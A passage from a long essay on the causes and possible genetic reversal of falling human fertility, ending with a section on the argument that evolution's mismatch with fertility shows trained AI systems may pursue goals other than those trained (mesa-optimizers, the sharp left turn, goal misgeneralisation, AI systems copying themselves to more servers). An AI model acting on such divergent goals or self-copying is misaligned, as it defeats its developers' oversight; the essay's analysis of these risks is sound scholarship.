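Parents in areas with the signal also named their babies after characters in the serials, so they were clearly paying attention. Prestige seems to work here much as Boyd and Richerson supposed, although the serials also displayed expensive homes and clothes, and viewers may have wanted those more than a small family. Either way, the effect is modest, since half a percentage point a year over 35 years comes to less than 0.2 births, compared with a national fall of four. Television could have had more influence indirectly if viewers influenced neighbours who had no set, but the estimate would already include some of those neighbours.

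### Windfalls and lighter work

Economic models with fixed preferences predict that people who receive a windfall will have more children, while an evolved drive to accumulate wealth might lead them to save the money or spend it on the children they already have.

David Cesarini and colleagues followed Swedish lottery players, whose winnings depended on chance. Men who won large sums were more likely to marry and less likely to divorce, and they had more children. Women's fertility showed no clear change. So money leads some people to have more children, and the effect on marriage suggests that it does so partly by making men more attractive as partners. This agrees with the British finding that richer men have more children because fewer of them are childless, but in the lottery study fatherhood can't have caused the men's winnings.

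Local booms have similar effects. When energy prices rose in the 1970s, men's earnings increased sharply in the coal-mining counties of Appalachia, and Dan Black and colleagues found that births there increased too. Melissa Kearney and Riley Wilson studied the more recent boom in shale oil and gas, and found about six more births a year per 1,000 young women for every extra $1,000 of production per person. The coal boom also increased marriages but the shale boom did not, which suggests that the norm of marrying before having children had weakened between the two booms.

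Lisa Dettling and Kearney estimated that a $10,000 rise in local house prices increased births by 5% among American homeowners and reduced them by 2.4% among people who did not own a home. Rising prices make owners wealthier and make space for a child more expensive for everyone else, so both results fit ordinary price reasoning.

Families in these studies did not put all their extra money into savings and schooling, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that people always accumulate. But the effects on births are far too small for money to be a likely remedy for very low fertility. They also go in the wrong direction to explain the transition. If extra income by itself slightly raises births, then something else that came with the income made births fall as countries grew richer. The Institute for Family Studies' *New paper explores complex factors behind declining fertility*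 quotes Kearney and Phillip Levine as conceding that standard economic factors and policies probably explain little of the recent decline in rich countries. They suspect a change in adults' priorities, which is harder to measure.

Parents responded very differently in the Arsi zone of Ethiopia, where few couples used contraception. Women there walked as far as 30 km to fetch water until a development project gave some villages taps. In *An Energy-Saving Development Initiative Increases Birth Rate and Childhood Malnutrition* (2006), Mhairi Gibson and Ruth Mace compared four years of births and deaths in eight villages, some with taps and some without, that were similar in size, altitude, ethnicity and religion. The villages with taps had lower infant mortality and a higher birth rate. But the women there were no better nourished, and the children were more likely to be malnourished and stunted,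 even after Gibson and Mace allowed for family size and wealth.

The higher birth rate fits Kaplan's account of foragers, since women who carry less have more energy to spare and conceive sooner. Lower infant mortality would have had the opposite effect, because a mother whose baby survives goes on breastfeeding, which delays her next conception. The malnutrition has at least two possible explanations. Food may have been divided among more children, or frail children who would previously have died may have survived and lowered the average.

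Engineers did not assign the taps at random, so the villages could have differed in ways nobody measured. Even so, the direction of the effect is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that easier lives or fewer infant deaths lead to smaller families. The old link between a mother's energy and her births still seems to hold where couples do not prevent pregnancy.

### Schooling and the twin tests

Between 1913 and 1932, a fund set up by the businessman Julius Rosenwald helped build nearly 5,000 schools for black children in the rural American South. Some women lived near a new school but were already too old to attend. The school did not change their own wages, but it made educating any children they had much cheaper. Becker's model predicts that such women will have fewer children and educate them more.

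The mothers among them had fewer children, but more of the women became mothers, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This makes sense if cheaper schooling makes having a child more attractive but a large family less so. Younger women, who could attend the schools themselves, postponed having children and had fewer of them, as one would expect if schooling improved their job prospects. So better schools for children can explain a shift from six children to three much more easily than a rise in childlessness.

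Economists use twin births to test the other half of the trade-off, whether an extra child harms its siblings. Suppose two couples each have one child and plan one more. The first couple has a single baby and the second has twins. The second couple now has a child it didn't plan, so comparing the two firstborns shows how an additional sibling affects a child.

Sandra Black, Paul Devereux and Kjell Salvanes studied family size and schooling using records for the whole population of Norway. Children from larger families had less schooling, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for birth order or used twin births to estimate the effect of family size. Joshua Angrist, Victor Lavy and Analia Schlosser also found no clear harm from larger families in Israel. In China, Hongbin Li, Junsen Zhang and Yi Zhu found that an extra child reduced schooling, mainly in the countryside,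 where public education was worse.

Twin births are not completely random. Sonia Bhalotra and Damian Clarke showed that healthier mothers are more likely to carry twins to term and also tend to have better-educated children. Studies that use twin births therefore understate how much an extra sibling reduces the other children's education. After correcting for this bias, they found a modest trade-off between the number of children and their education. Parents of twins may also protect the firstborn's schooling by cutting their own spending. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder point out that siblings don't have to divide every family resource. A family's good reputation, for example, is worth as much to four children as to two.

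Becker's theory is mainly about how parents respond when the price or return of schooling changes, as the mothers near Rosenwald schools did, so these results do not refute it. But they make it harder to explain why Norwegian parents would stop at two children for the sake of their children's education, when a third child would have done it so little harm. The parents may have misjudged that harm, or they may have been trying to give their children something that years of schooling don't measure, such as their own bedroom or a start in the housing market. They may also have stopped for their own sake.

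### Explanations compared in the same population

Fertility in Matlab fell from 6.7 to 2.6 in the 44 years to 2010. Shenk, Towner and colleagues (2013), in *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models of fertility*, tested which explanation best fitted the decline. They combined long-running local birth and death records with interviews of 799 women aged 20–64 who had been married for at least five years. According to Medical News Today, they considered 64 factors and grouped them under three explanations: the risk of losing children, the costs and benefits to parents of investing in themselves and their children, and the spread of small-family norms.

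They then ranked statistical models built from each set of factors by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for each extra factor because adding factors never worsens the fit. Economic models came first, both for total births and for surviving children. The strongest factors included women's education, work outside farming and wage labour. Shenk and colleagues also found that the explanations worked better in combination than ranking them separately would suggest, and they think several causes together made the decline so fast.

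The main weakness of the result is probably that the ranking depends on how one classifies the factors. Education could count as economic or cultural, and whichever explanation includes it has a large advantage, since education is the best single predictor of fertility in many populations.

*Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use* made a similar comparison in rural Poland, with a different result. The model based on a woman's friends and relatives outperformed the socioeconomic model in explaining whether she used contraception, by 102 points on a scale where a gap of ten is usually considered strong evidence. For artificial methods alone, it outperformed the next-best model by 65 points. However, women who use contraception don't necessarily have few children, and people may find it easier to copy a method than a family size.

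Snopkowski and Hillard Kaplan carried out the Bolivian study, *A Synthetic Biosocial Model of Fertility Transition* (2014), with about 500 women in the town of San Borja. They put the explanations in one diagram of possible causes, from a woman's parents and schooling through her friends, work and contraception to her births, and estimated the strength of each link. Women who expected to invest more in each child had fewer births, as Kaplan's theory predicts. Women whose friends and relatives had small families also had fewer, as cultural theories predict. Women whose work was hard to combine with childcare had their first birth later but did not have fewer births overall, so the explanation based on the cost of a mother's time had the least support of the three.

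Contraception explained part of the link between education and births, but none of the link between births and friends' behaviour or expected investment. This is slightly surprising, because a friend's example must affect births by some physical means, but the measure of contraception may have been too crude. In an earlier thesis on the same town, *Testing Hypotheses of the Demographic Transition in San Borja, Bolivia* (2011), Snopkowski had found support for both Kaplan's theory and contraceptive knowledge. Kaplan's theory therefore ranked first in both studies, with a different explanation second in each.

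Snopkowski and colleagues later analyzed Matlab, San Borja and the Polish villages together, using comparable measures. Older women averaged 5.1 births in Matlab, 6.2 in San Borja and 3.8 in the Polish villages.

| Link to number of births | Matlab | San Borja | Rural Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| More child deaths locally | More births | More births | No clear link |
| Better-educated husband | Fewer | No clear link | Fewer |
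| Friends or neighbours with more children | More | Weak or unclear | More |
| Greater household wealth | More for land, no clear link for income | Fewer | More |

Education was associated with more paid work and a later first birth in all three places, but these led to fewer births only in Poland. Only 5% of the Matlab women had ever worked for wages, so a theory based on women's lost earnings can't explain much there. Child deaths were linked to fertility only where child mortality was high until recently. Explanations based on social networks had the most consistent support overall, which fits poorly with the earlier conclusion that economics mattered most in Matlab. Friends' influence in San Borja was also weaker than in Snopkowski and Kaplan's own analysis of the town.

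These disagreements are to be expected when the possible causes are correlated with each other. In Matlab, the "network" was everyone in a woman's family compound, and neighbours share land, a clinic and a school as well as opinions. Snopkowski and colleagues say that their method cannot establish causes. They also removed poorly fitting links until the model fitted well, which tends to make the remaining links look more certain than they are.

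Comparisons between countries have the same difficulty. *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (2025) finds that countries with more schooling, higher incomes or lower mortality have lower fertility, as the classic theories predict. But over the past 60 years, the countries that improved most on these measures did not have much larger fertility declines than the others. The paper argues that marriage and inheritance customs and the spread of norms help explain the mismatch between these two patterns.

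### The baby boom

In the United States the total fertility rate rose from about 2.2 in the mid-1930s to about 3.7 in 1957. Couples were partly catching up on births they had postponed in the Depression and the war, but women born in the late 1920s also had more children over their lives than women born twenty years earlier. Many other rich countries had a boom too, and in neutral Sweden births began to rise in the 1930s. In a 2013 review, Jan Van Bavel and David Reher stress that much of the increase came from more people marrying, and marrying younger.

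The baby boom helps separate the causes because births rose while almost all the trends that are supposed to reduce them continued. Child mortality was falling, schooling was getting longer, contraception was improving, and families were moving to cities and suburbs away from their relatives. Any theory that relies on one of these trends alone, including the theory that people have fewer children as they lose touch with kin, predicts that births would have kept falling.

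Economists have tried to explain the baby boom by looking for a change that made having children easier or safer. Jeremy Greenwood and colleagues proposed that washing machines and other appliances made children less work. Martha Bailey and William Collins tested this and found that births did not rise more in American counties where appliances spread faster. The Amish also had a baby boom, though they used few modern appliances. Stefania Albanesi and Claudia Olivetti pointed instead to safer childbirth. American deaths in childbirth fell by over 90% between 1930 and the late 1950s, and births rose more in states where the fall was larger. This is a better explanation, but childbirth stayed safer in the 1960s, when births dropped again. Albanesi and Olivetti attribute that drop to the next generation of women, who could expect to survive motherhood and so invested more in their own education.

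Matthias Doepke, Moshe Hazan and Yishay Maoz attributed the baby boom to the Second World War. They argued that many women took jobs during the war and kept them afterwards, so younger women faced more competition for work and had children instead. The theory also explains the later fall in fertility, since those older workers eventually retired. It less easily explains why fertility in Sweden rose before the war began.

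Richard Easterlin's explanation is the closest to a theory about motives. He argued that people judge whether they can afford a family by comparing their income with the standard of living they grew up with. Couples who grew up in the Depression and found good jobs in the 1950s felt rich, so they married early and had large families. Their children grew up in comfort, entered a crowded labour market and felt poor by comparison. In the small model of parents who want children of good standing, income rose faster than the cost of standing for about twenty years, and births rose as the model predicts.

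But Easterlin's theory also predicted another boom. The small generation born in the 1970s should have had good job prospects and large families, but it did not. Something else had changed by then, perhaps women's careers or the age at which people expected to marry.

Evolved motives can't have changed between 1935 and 1957, yet family size rose from two children to three in the same industrial society. If mismatch theories are right, whatever feature of modern life leads to small families must have weakened for two decades while cities, schools and wages kept growing. Competition for status could be that feature, but someone would have to show that it eased in the 1940s and 1950s. Cultural theories have a similar gap, because saying that large families came back into fashion doesn't explain why this happened in so many countries at once.

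The table compares the best available test of each cause.

| Cause | Best design | Size of effect | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive supply | Matlab villages with and without the intensive programme | 16% lower fertility for two decades, almost no gap by 2005 | Declines before modern methods, and why couples wanted fewer children |
| Small-family norms | Arrival of Globo's signal in different parts of Brazil | 5% lower chance of a birth each year | Most of Brazil's decline, and why small families gained prestige |
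| Division of property | French inheritance reform of 1793 | Between half a child and one child fewer | Declines where inheritance rules stayed the same |
| Money | Swedish lottery wins | More children for men, no clear change for women | Why births fell as countries grew richer |
| Women's physical workload | Ethiopian villages with and without taps | Higher birth rate where work became lighter | Low fertility where couples prevent pregnancy |
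| Schooling for children | Rosenwald schools, for women too old to attend | Smaller families but more mothers, with little net change | Childlessness and very low fertility |
| Harm to siblings | Twin births in Norway, Israel and China | Little or no loss of schooling in Norway and Israel, some in rural China | Why parents with free schools stop at two |
| Child deaths | Comparison of areas within Matlab and San Borja | More births where more children died, but only a correlation | Differences in fertility where nearly all children survive |

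## Genetic evidence on whether the divergence will last

If people with more children leave more descendants, as they did in Sweden and Finland, then any inherited trait that leads to larger families should be spreading now. Natural selection would slowly reverse the fall in births, and today's low fertility would last only until the population had adapted genetically to its changed environment. For this to happen, family size must be partly heritable, and the traits that raise births today must keep raising them for many generations.

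### How far family size is heritable

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within one population that is associated with genetic differences between people. Researchers have traditionally estimated it by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary, so doubling the difference between the trait's correlation in identical twins and its correlation in fraternal twins gives a rough estimate. For example, if identical twins' numbers of children correlated at 0.35 and fraternal twins' at 0.20, heritability would be 0.30.

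Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen published the best-known study of this kind in 1999, using Danish twins. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reports that heritability among women in the Danish study was close to zero before the demographic transition and as high as 0.4–0.5 during it. It was still substantial among twins born in 1953–1964. *Genetics and Reproductive Behaviour* (Mills and Tropf, 2024) gives a heritability range of 24–43% for women's number of children and 24–28% for men's. A few studies, including one in the United States, found no genetic effect.

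The statistician R. A. Fisher's theory of selection predicts the near-zero heritability found before the transition. Selection removes genetic differences that strongly affect fitness, so in a stable environment a trait as close to fitness as number of children should have little heritability. The rise in heritability during the transition suggests that under new conditions, existing genetic differences began to affect how many children people had. That fits a mismatch account, but it would also happen if couples gained more choice over family size, because inherited differences in taste or temperament could then affect it. Stulp and colleagues point out that heritability also rises when people's environments become more alike.

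Twin studies may overestimate heritability if identical twins copy each other's family plans more than fraternal twins do. A newer method avoids this problem by testing whether unrelated people who are slightly more alike genetically also have more similar numbers of children. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp et al., 2015) applied this method to British and Dutch women and found that common genetic variants accounted for 10% of the variation in number of children and 15% of the variation in age at first birth. These figures leave out rare variants, so total heritability is probably higher.

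Comparisons of parents and children also suggest fairly weak inheritance. In 1930 Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and inferred a heritability of about 0.4. In *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, people over 40 had about 4% more children for each extra sibling. Where the average is two children, that is only 0.08 of a child, which implies a heritability of about 0.16 by Fisher's reasoning. Some of the resemblance between parents and children must also come from upbringing.

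Genome-wide association studies look for the variants responsible by testing millions of them one at a time in very large samples. The largest so far, *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (Mathieson, Day, Barban and colleagues, 2023), found 43 regions of the genome associated with number of children or childlessness among 785,604 people of European ancestry. Such studies can also produce a polygenic score, which sums the small effects of many variants into one number for each person. Mills and Tropf report that an early score explained about 0.2% of the variation in number of children. Scores from larger samples now explain up to 6% of the variation in some reproductive traits.

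### What selection favours now

Tropf and colleagues found that British and Dutch women with genes associated with having a first child early also tended to have more children, so they passed those genes on more often. Selection may also be acting on other traits that affect births, including ambition. Collins quotes Fisher's prediction that economic ambition would gradually weaken, because ambitious parents limit their families, and that moral aversion to limiting families would grow stronger.

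The closest thing to a test of Fisher's prediction comes from Iceland. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Kong, Frigge and colleagues calculated polygenic scores for education for 109,120 Icelanders. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, and the effect was stronger in women. This pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for how much education people had received, so these variants don't reduce births only by keeping people in school.

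Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard units per decade, or 0.03 per thirty-year generation. Because the score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, Kong and colleagues think the whole genetic component could be falling two or three times as fast, by 0.06–0.09 per generation.

These changes have had little practical effect so far. Mills and Tropf cite a score that explained about 3.2% of the variation in education. If the Icelandic score is similar and years of schooling have a standard deviation of three, the measured decline reduces schooling by about six days per generation. According to ZME Science, Kari Stefansson, who co-wrote the Icelandic study, said education levels had been rising for decades despite the selection.

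The Icelandic result fits Kaplan's theory, since the people most inclined to invest in education would be the ones whose motives now most reduce their number of descendants. But an education score doesn't measure parental investment or ambition. People also get both their genetic variants and their upbringing from their parents, so the score may partly reflect family background.

Selection also acts on the biology of reproduction. Some of the regions that Mathieson and colleagues identified are related to puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis and menopause. One region, which contains the *FADS* genes, has been under selection for thousands of years and still is, so not all current selection is a response to modern life. *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* adds that studies of this kind mostly detect common variants and miss those that selection is strongly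 removing.

### How fast births could rise

Suppose a quarter of people have no children, half have two and a quarter have four. The mean and variance are both 2. Half of the next generation come from families with two children and half from families with four, so the average child comes from a family with three, one more than the mean. If heritability is 0.2, children inherit a fifth of that difference, and average fertility should rise by 0.2 children in a generation.

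The same answer comes from the additive genetic variance, the part of the variation that parents pass on predictably. It equals heritability times total variance, 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Dividing by the mean gives the expected rise:

0.4/2 = 0.2 children per generation.

Common variants alone suggest a heritability of 0.1, which would make the rise 0.1. The table shows how long fertility would take to return to 2.1 if the variance stayed equal to the mean, generations lasted thirty years and nothing else changed.

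| Heritability | Rise per generation | Time to recover from 1.5 | Time to recover from 0.7, about Taiwan's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 180 years | 420 years |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 90 years | 210 years |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 60 years | 140 years |

This is fast for natural selection, because selection acts directly on number of children, the main component of fitness. But it is slow compared with recorded changes in fertility. At its pace since 1990, world fertility falls by about 0.9 children per woman in thirty years, and a rise of 0.2 from selection would offset less than a quarter of that.

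### How a changing environment can cancel the gain

Environmental change can cancel the effect of selection most simply by shifting births in the opposite direction. Selection has favoured genes for earlier first births, yet women in most industrial countries now have their first child at 28–29 on average, four to five years later than in the 1970s. Mills and Tropf conclude that longer education, paid work and effective contraception influenced this timing much more than selection did.

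A new environment can also change which genes raise fertility. For example, impulsive people might have more unplanned births where contraception depends on taking a daily pill, but not where most couples use implants. Variants that spread because they made people more impulsive would then no longer raise births once most couples switched to implants. If half of the genetic advantage disappeared this way, the expected rise of 0.2 would shrink to 0.1.

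There is some evidence that genetic effects on family size change with time and place. Mills and Tropf describe a 2017 study of 35,062 people from six countries, in which combining data from different countries and periods hid up to 75% of the genetic effect on number of children but none of the effect on height. The genes that affect family size therefore seem to depend much more on time and place than those that affect height, which seem to be the same everywhere. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* reports heritability estimates that fluctuated considerably from decade to decade and were higher when average fertility was lower. Those estimates include some effects of upbringing, however, because they come from doubling the correlations between relatives.

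### The dispute over recovery

Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?*, question on evolutionary grounds the common assumption that the demographic transition is irreversible. They argue that genes partly influence fertility and that people also respond to social and ecological conditions. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, had gone further, proposing that a recent rise in rich countries' fertility was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels.

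Collins and Page put inheritance into the United Nations' population model. The UN's version assumes that after the transition each country's fertility fluctuates around a long-term average. They replaced this with the equation

Δ*f* = (*h*²/*g*)(*θ* − *f*),

where *f* is current fertility, *h*² is heritability, *g* is the number of five-year periods in a generation and *θ* is the average size of the families that children grow up in. They assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes *θ* exactly one child larger than *f*. With a heritability of 0.3 and six periods per generation, fertility rises by 0.05 every five years.

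| Projection for the end of the century | UN-style model | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

So far, fertility has fallen instead. The UN's latest estimate of world fertility, 2.25, is already close to the level that Collins and Page projected for 2095–2100. *Replacement Fertility* (2024) reports that South Korea's rate fell from 0.92 in 2019 to 0.72 in 2023, and that Spain's was 1.16 in 2022. A few years of data can't refute a forecast about several generations, but the fall shows how easily other causes can outweigh a rise of 0.05 every five years.

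Collins and Page acknowledge that their forecast leaves out new shocks and lifestyles. They argue that fertility could still recover, because the growing part of the population is people who kept having children despite contraception, women's employment and low child mortality. A further fall would need a cause that these people aren't already resistant to. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, reply that the model implies constantly rising fertility after the transition, which developed countries had not seen over the previous half-century.

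*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) presents a model in which fertility can either recover or stay low. The model separates the lifestyle a person would prefer from the one they adopt. At the start, 80% of people would prefer a small-family lifestyle, but nobody has an example to copy. Once an example appears, it spreads quickly and births fall. Fertility then recovers unless new small-family lifestyles keep appearing and children can depart from their parents' preferences.

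The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, finds it suspicious that selection would reverse the decline now when it hasn't in the past few centuries. French births began falling roughly eight generations ago. A steady gain of 0.2 children per woman each generation would have added 1.6 by now, yet French fertility is below replacement. A co-author of Collins and Page's paper replied that anyone predicting a permanent decline must explain how culture can keep offsetting the accumulating effect of selection. Both points seem right. French fertility might have fallen further without selection, but nobody can observe that alternative.

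### Religious groups and cultural inheritance

People who expect fertility to recover often point to religious groups with large families. A contributor to *demography and destiny*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that groups such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews will gradually replace those with low fertility. That depends on how many children they have and how many of those children stay in the group.

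Arenberg and colleagues express this as a simple condition. Let *F* be the number of daughters per woman in a high-fertility group and *p* the share of those daughters who grow up to have the group's high fertility. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks when

*pF* < 1.

A group averaging six children per woman, about three of them daughters, grows as long as more than a third of the daughters stay in the group. A group averaging 2.4 children per woman, or 1.2 daughters, must keep more than 83% of them to grow.

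Suppose that 1% of a population belongs to a group whose women have an average of three daughters, 80% of whom stay in the group, while women outside it average 0.75 daughters. The group becomes a majority in the fifth generation. But if its fertility falls to 1.2 daughters per woman and 80% still stay, the group shrinks by 4% each generation and eventually disappears.

A population can still shrink when people from outside join its high-fertility group. In another example from Arenberg and colleagues, high-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom stay in the high-fertility group. Low-fertility women have an average of 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom join the high-fertility group. That group eventually makes up about three-quarters of the population, but the total still shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. Daughters tend to resemble their mothers in this example, so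 a correlation between parents' and children's family sizes can't show that a population will grow.

High-fertility groups have also been having fewer children. Arenberg and colleagues found falling fertility in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries and in all 16 groups into which they divided Indian women. In the United States, completed fertility was about 20% lower for women born in the 1970s than for those born in the 1940s, both among those who attended religious services and among those who did not. The share of Americans who described themselves as religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. These figures are strong evidence against a general religious takeover. They are less informative about closed communities such as the Amish, which are a tiny part of the religious population.

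A child raised in a closed community such as the Amish inherits both its parents' genes and their way of life. If people who leave the community soon start having families as small as their new neighbours', then its norms probably caused the large families. If they go on having many children, inherited traits are a more plausible cause, although growing up with many siblings could have the same effect. Twin studies can't settle this because they mostly compare people in the general population, few of whom belong to closed groups. In those studies, genes matter more than shared upbringing, but that may not be true of the difference between the Amish and other Americans.

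If these communities grow, average fertility could rise without any change in people's evolved motives. Because the communities reward large families, the same desires for status and well-provided children would lead members to have more children. But this rise could end within a generation if the communities' norms changed or more of their children left. It would become partly genetic only if inherited traits affected who stayed or how many children they had.

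### Whether people could become less fertile

Some researchers expect genetic change to lower fertility further. In *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, Aitken (2024) proposed a "post-transition trap", in which small families reduce the species' ability to conceive. When most couples want only two children, conceiving easily gives little advantage over conceiving slowly. Selection then removes harmful mutations less effectively, and assisted reproduction may weaken selection further.

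Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, argue that the trap is no longer just a hypothesis. They agree that the fall in births was too quick, and too dependent on social and economic causes, for directional selection to have changed people's reproductive biology. But they think a few generations of weaker selection against harmful mutations are enough to reduce the ability to conceive.

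That timescale seems doubtful. Weaker selection lets harmful variants persist, but it doesn't by itself make them more common, so damage builds up only as new mutations occur. Later childbearing may also strengthen selection for genes that preserve fertility into the late thirties, because a woman who starts trying for children at 35 loses more from an early menopause than one who had her last child at 30.

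### How long the lag could last

Even if fertility returned to replacement level, people would not be maximising fitness, since the number of descendants in the Uppsala data did not peak at any family size. Selection would continue to favour larger families until an extra child no longer produced more descendants. If fertility rose by 0.2 children per generation, an increase from two children to four would take ten generations, or about 300 years. Schools, contraception and work are unlikely to stay the same for that long, and each change could alter both the family size that maximises fitness and the genes that lead to it.

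The correction also may not restore the link between existing motives and fitness. Selection could increase births by favouring a stronger desire for babies, less concern with status or a later menopause. If it mainly favoured a later menopause, people might have more children without any change in what they want.

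## What the case is said to show about trained AI systems

Writers on AI safety use low fertility as an example of a process that selected for one thing and produced minds that want another. Their argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured traits that raised fitness.
2. The minds it produced want other things, such as food, sex, standing and the welfare of their children.
3. Once technology widened people's options, acting on those wants no longer led to as many descendants as people could have had.
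4. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the ways that matter here.
5. So a trained system may also want something other than what its developers trained it for, and may act on it once it has options that it lacked in training.

Most of the dispute is about whether training resembles selection. Evidence about births can't show that it does, though it can support the claims about what people want and how those wants affect fitness.

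### From an illustration to a forecast

An early version of the argument appears in *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He imagined agents that care only about genetic fitness. Unlike real people, they would have sex only to reproduce, and would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced terms for this idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A training procedure, which they call the base optimizer, searches for a model that scores well on some objective. If that model compares possible actions against an objective of its own, they call it a mesa-optimizer. Programmers write only the first objective. The model's own objective is whatever correlated with good scores in training, so the two may diverge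 outside training. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its behaviour in those mazes can't show which.

In the biological version, natural selection is the base optimizer and human brains are the mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues give the decision not to have children as a possible example of behaviour that serves people's own objectives but does poorly on natural selection's objective. In a footnote, they call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

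Nate Soares and Yudkowsky later relied on the case more heavily. Soares made it the central analogy for what he called the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI's abilities start to work in many new areas while its good behaviour fails to carry over. In his analogy, apes ate and had sex without understanding fitness, and when their descendants became able to reason about it, they invented condoms. Yudkowsky wrote, in a passage that Kaj Sotala (2023) quotes in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, that people's alignment with fitness survived the introduction of farming and broke much later, when many new technologies, including contraception, arrived in quick succession.

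Fertility in France and England fell long before the pill, so the history of births is better evidence for the fast burst than for the role of contraception.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) compares AI training with natural selection. A LessWrong post on selective breeding as an alternate analogy describes this comparison as their primary argument that training by gradient descent can't make an AI safe. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps that improve its score. The book also uses the comparison to argue that a trained system's goals are hard to predict. According to Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom, two of its examples are humans' liking for ice cream and peacocks' enormous tails, which nobody could easily have foreseen that selection would produce.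 Using the analogy to support a forecast, rather than to explain a concept as Hubinger and colleagues did, requires much closer agreement between evolution and training.

### Two ways to match evolution with training

The AI researcher Quintin Pope offers the main rival to Hubinger and colleagues' version in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). He compares the training of a model to a brain's learning within one lifetime, so natural selection corresponds to whatever designed the rewards and the learning method.

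| | Selection as the training of a model's weights | Selection as the designer of a reward system |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of natural selection | The procedure that adjusts the weights | The developers who choose the rewards and the learning method |
| Counterpart of learning within a lifetime | What the finished model does with new information | The training that forms the model's goals |
| Target | Fitness, as the counterpart of the training objective | Fitness, as the counterpart of what the developers want |
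| Proxy | Evolved motives, as the counterpart of goals the model picked up | Inborn pleasures and pains, as the counterpart of the reward signal |
| New environment | Modern life, as the counterpart of use after training | A modern upbringing, as the counterpart of a new training run on different data |
| What goes wrong | Goal misgeneralisation: the model competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training | The same rewards produce different goals when the data change |

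Two women with the same inherited motives might grow up in different settings, one in a farming village in 1850 and the other in a modern city. If selection corresponds to training a model's weights, the women are like copies of one trained model working in different conditions. If selection instead corresponds to designing a reward system, they are like two models from separate training runs, and the difference between them can't show how a single model would behave in new conditions.

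Research on fertility doesn't clearly favour either version. The Amish have much larger families than other Americans, which suggests that upbringing can greatly change how many children people want. But Brazil's television serials reduced births among women in the later childbearing years, who had grown up long before. Adults go on learning, though, so these women were not equivalent to an AI model whose training has finished.

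The right comparison also depends on why births fell. If Kaplan is correct that births fell because an old motive to invest in children met modern returns on schooling, the case looks like goal misgeneralisation. If people mainly copied prestigious neighbours and strangers, the case is closer to a group of AI systems that keep learning from one another after training. The blogger dynomight worries about that possibility in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, because the ideas that spread best among such systems might be ones about copying themselves to more servers. If parents always wanted both comfort and children, and only the prices changed, their goals did not shift.

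### Whether fitness was ever the goal

Sotala argues that the first step of the argument misdescribes natural selection. He imagines a breeder selecting for light colour among 100 moths. At the start, 60% of the copies of a gene are the light version and 40% are the dark version. The breeder lets all the light moths breed, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each original copy of the light version leaves 45 copies on average and each copy of the dark version leaves 32.5. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and these numbers, which are the fitnesses of the two versions, only measure how strongly he favoured it.

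The traits that natural selection favours also keep changing. Dark moths did better in sooty English cities, and light ones did better again once the air was cleaner. Sotala concludes that selection never consistently favoured a single goal that people could adopt. Instead, people evolved several desires, including for sex, for having children and for looking after them, and most people still have these desires. People also limited their families through infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception, and foragers had smaller families than farmers. Developers, by contrast, can reward the same thing throughout training, so Sotala expects a trained system to be more likely than a human to do what it was selected for.

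Some philosophy of biology supports his reading of fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) argues that fitness, under each of four definitions, can measure the intensity of selection. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* notes that philosophers have defined selection both by differences in fitness and by the effects of particular traits, so the question is not settled.

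People can fall short of maximum fitness even though, as Sotala rightly says, nothing in nature pursued fitness as a goal. In the Uppsala records, people with four children left more descendants than people with two, and this is true however we describe selection. His point about foragers explains less than it seems to, because although foragers may have had fewer children than farmers, they had far more than people in rich countries have today.

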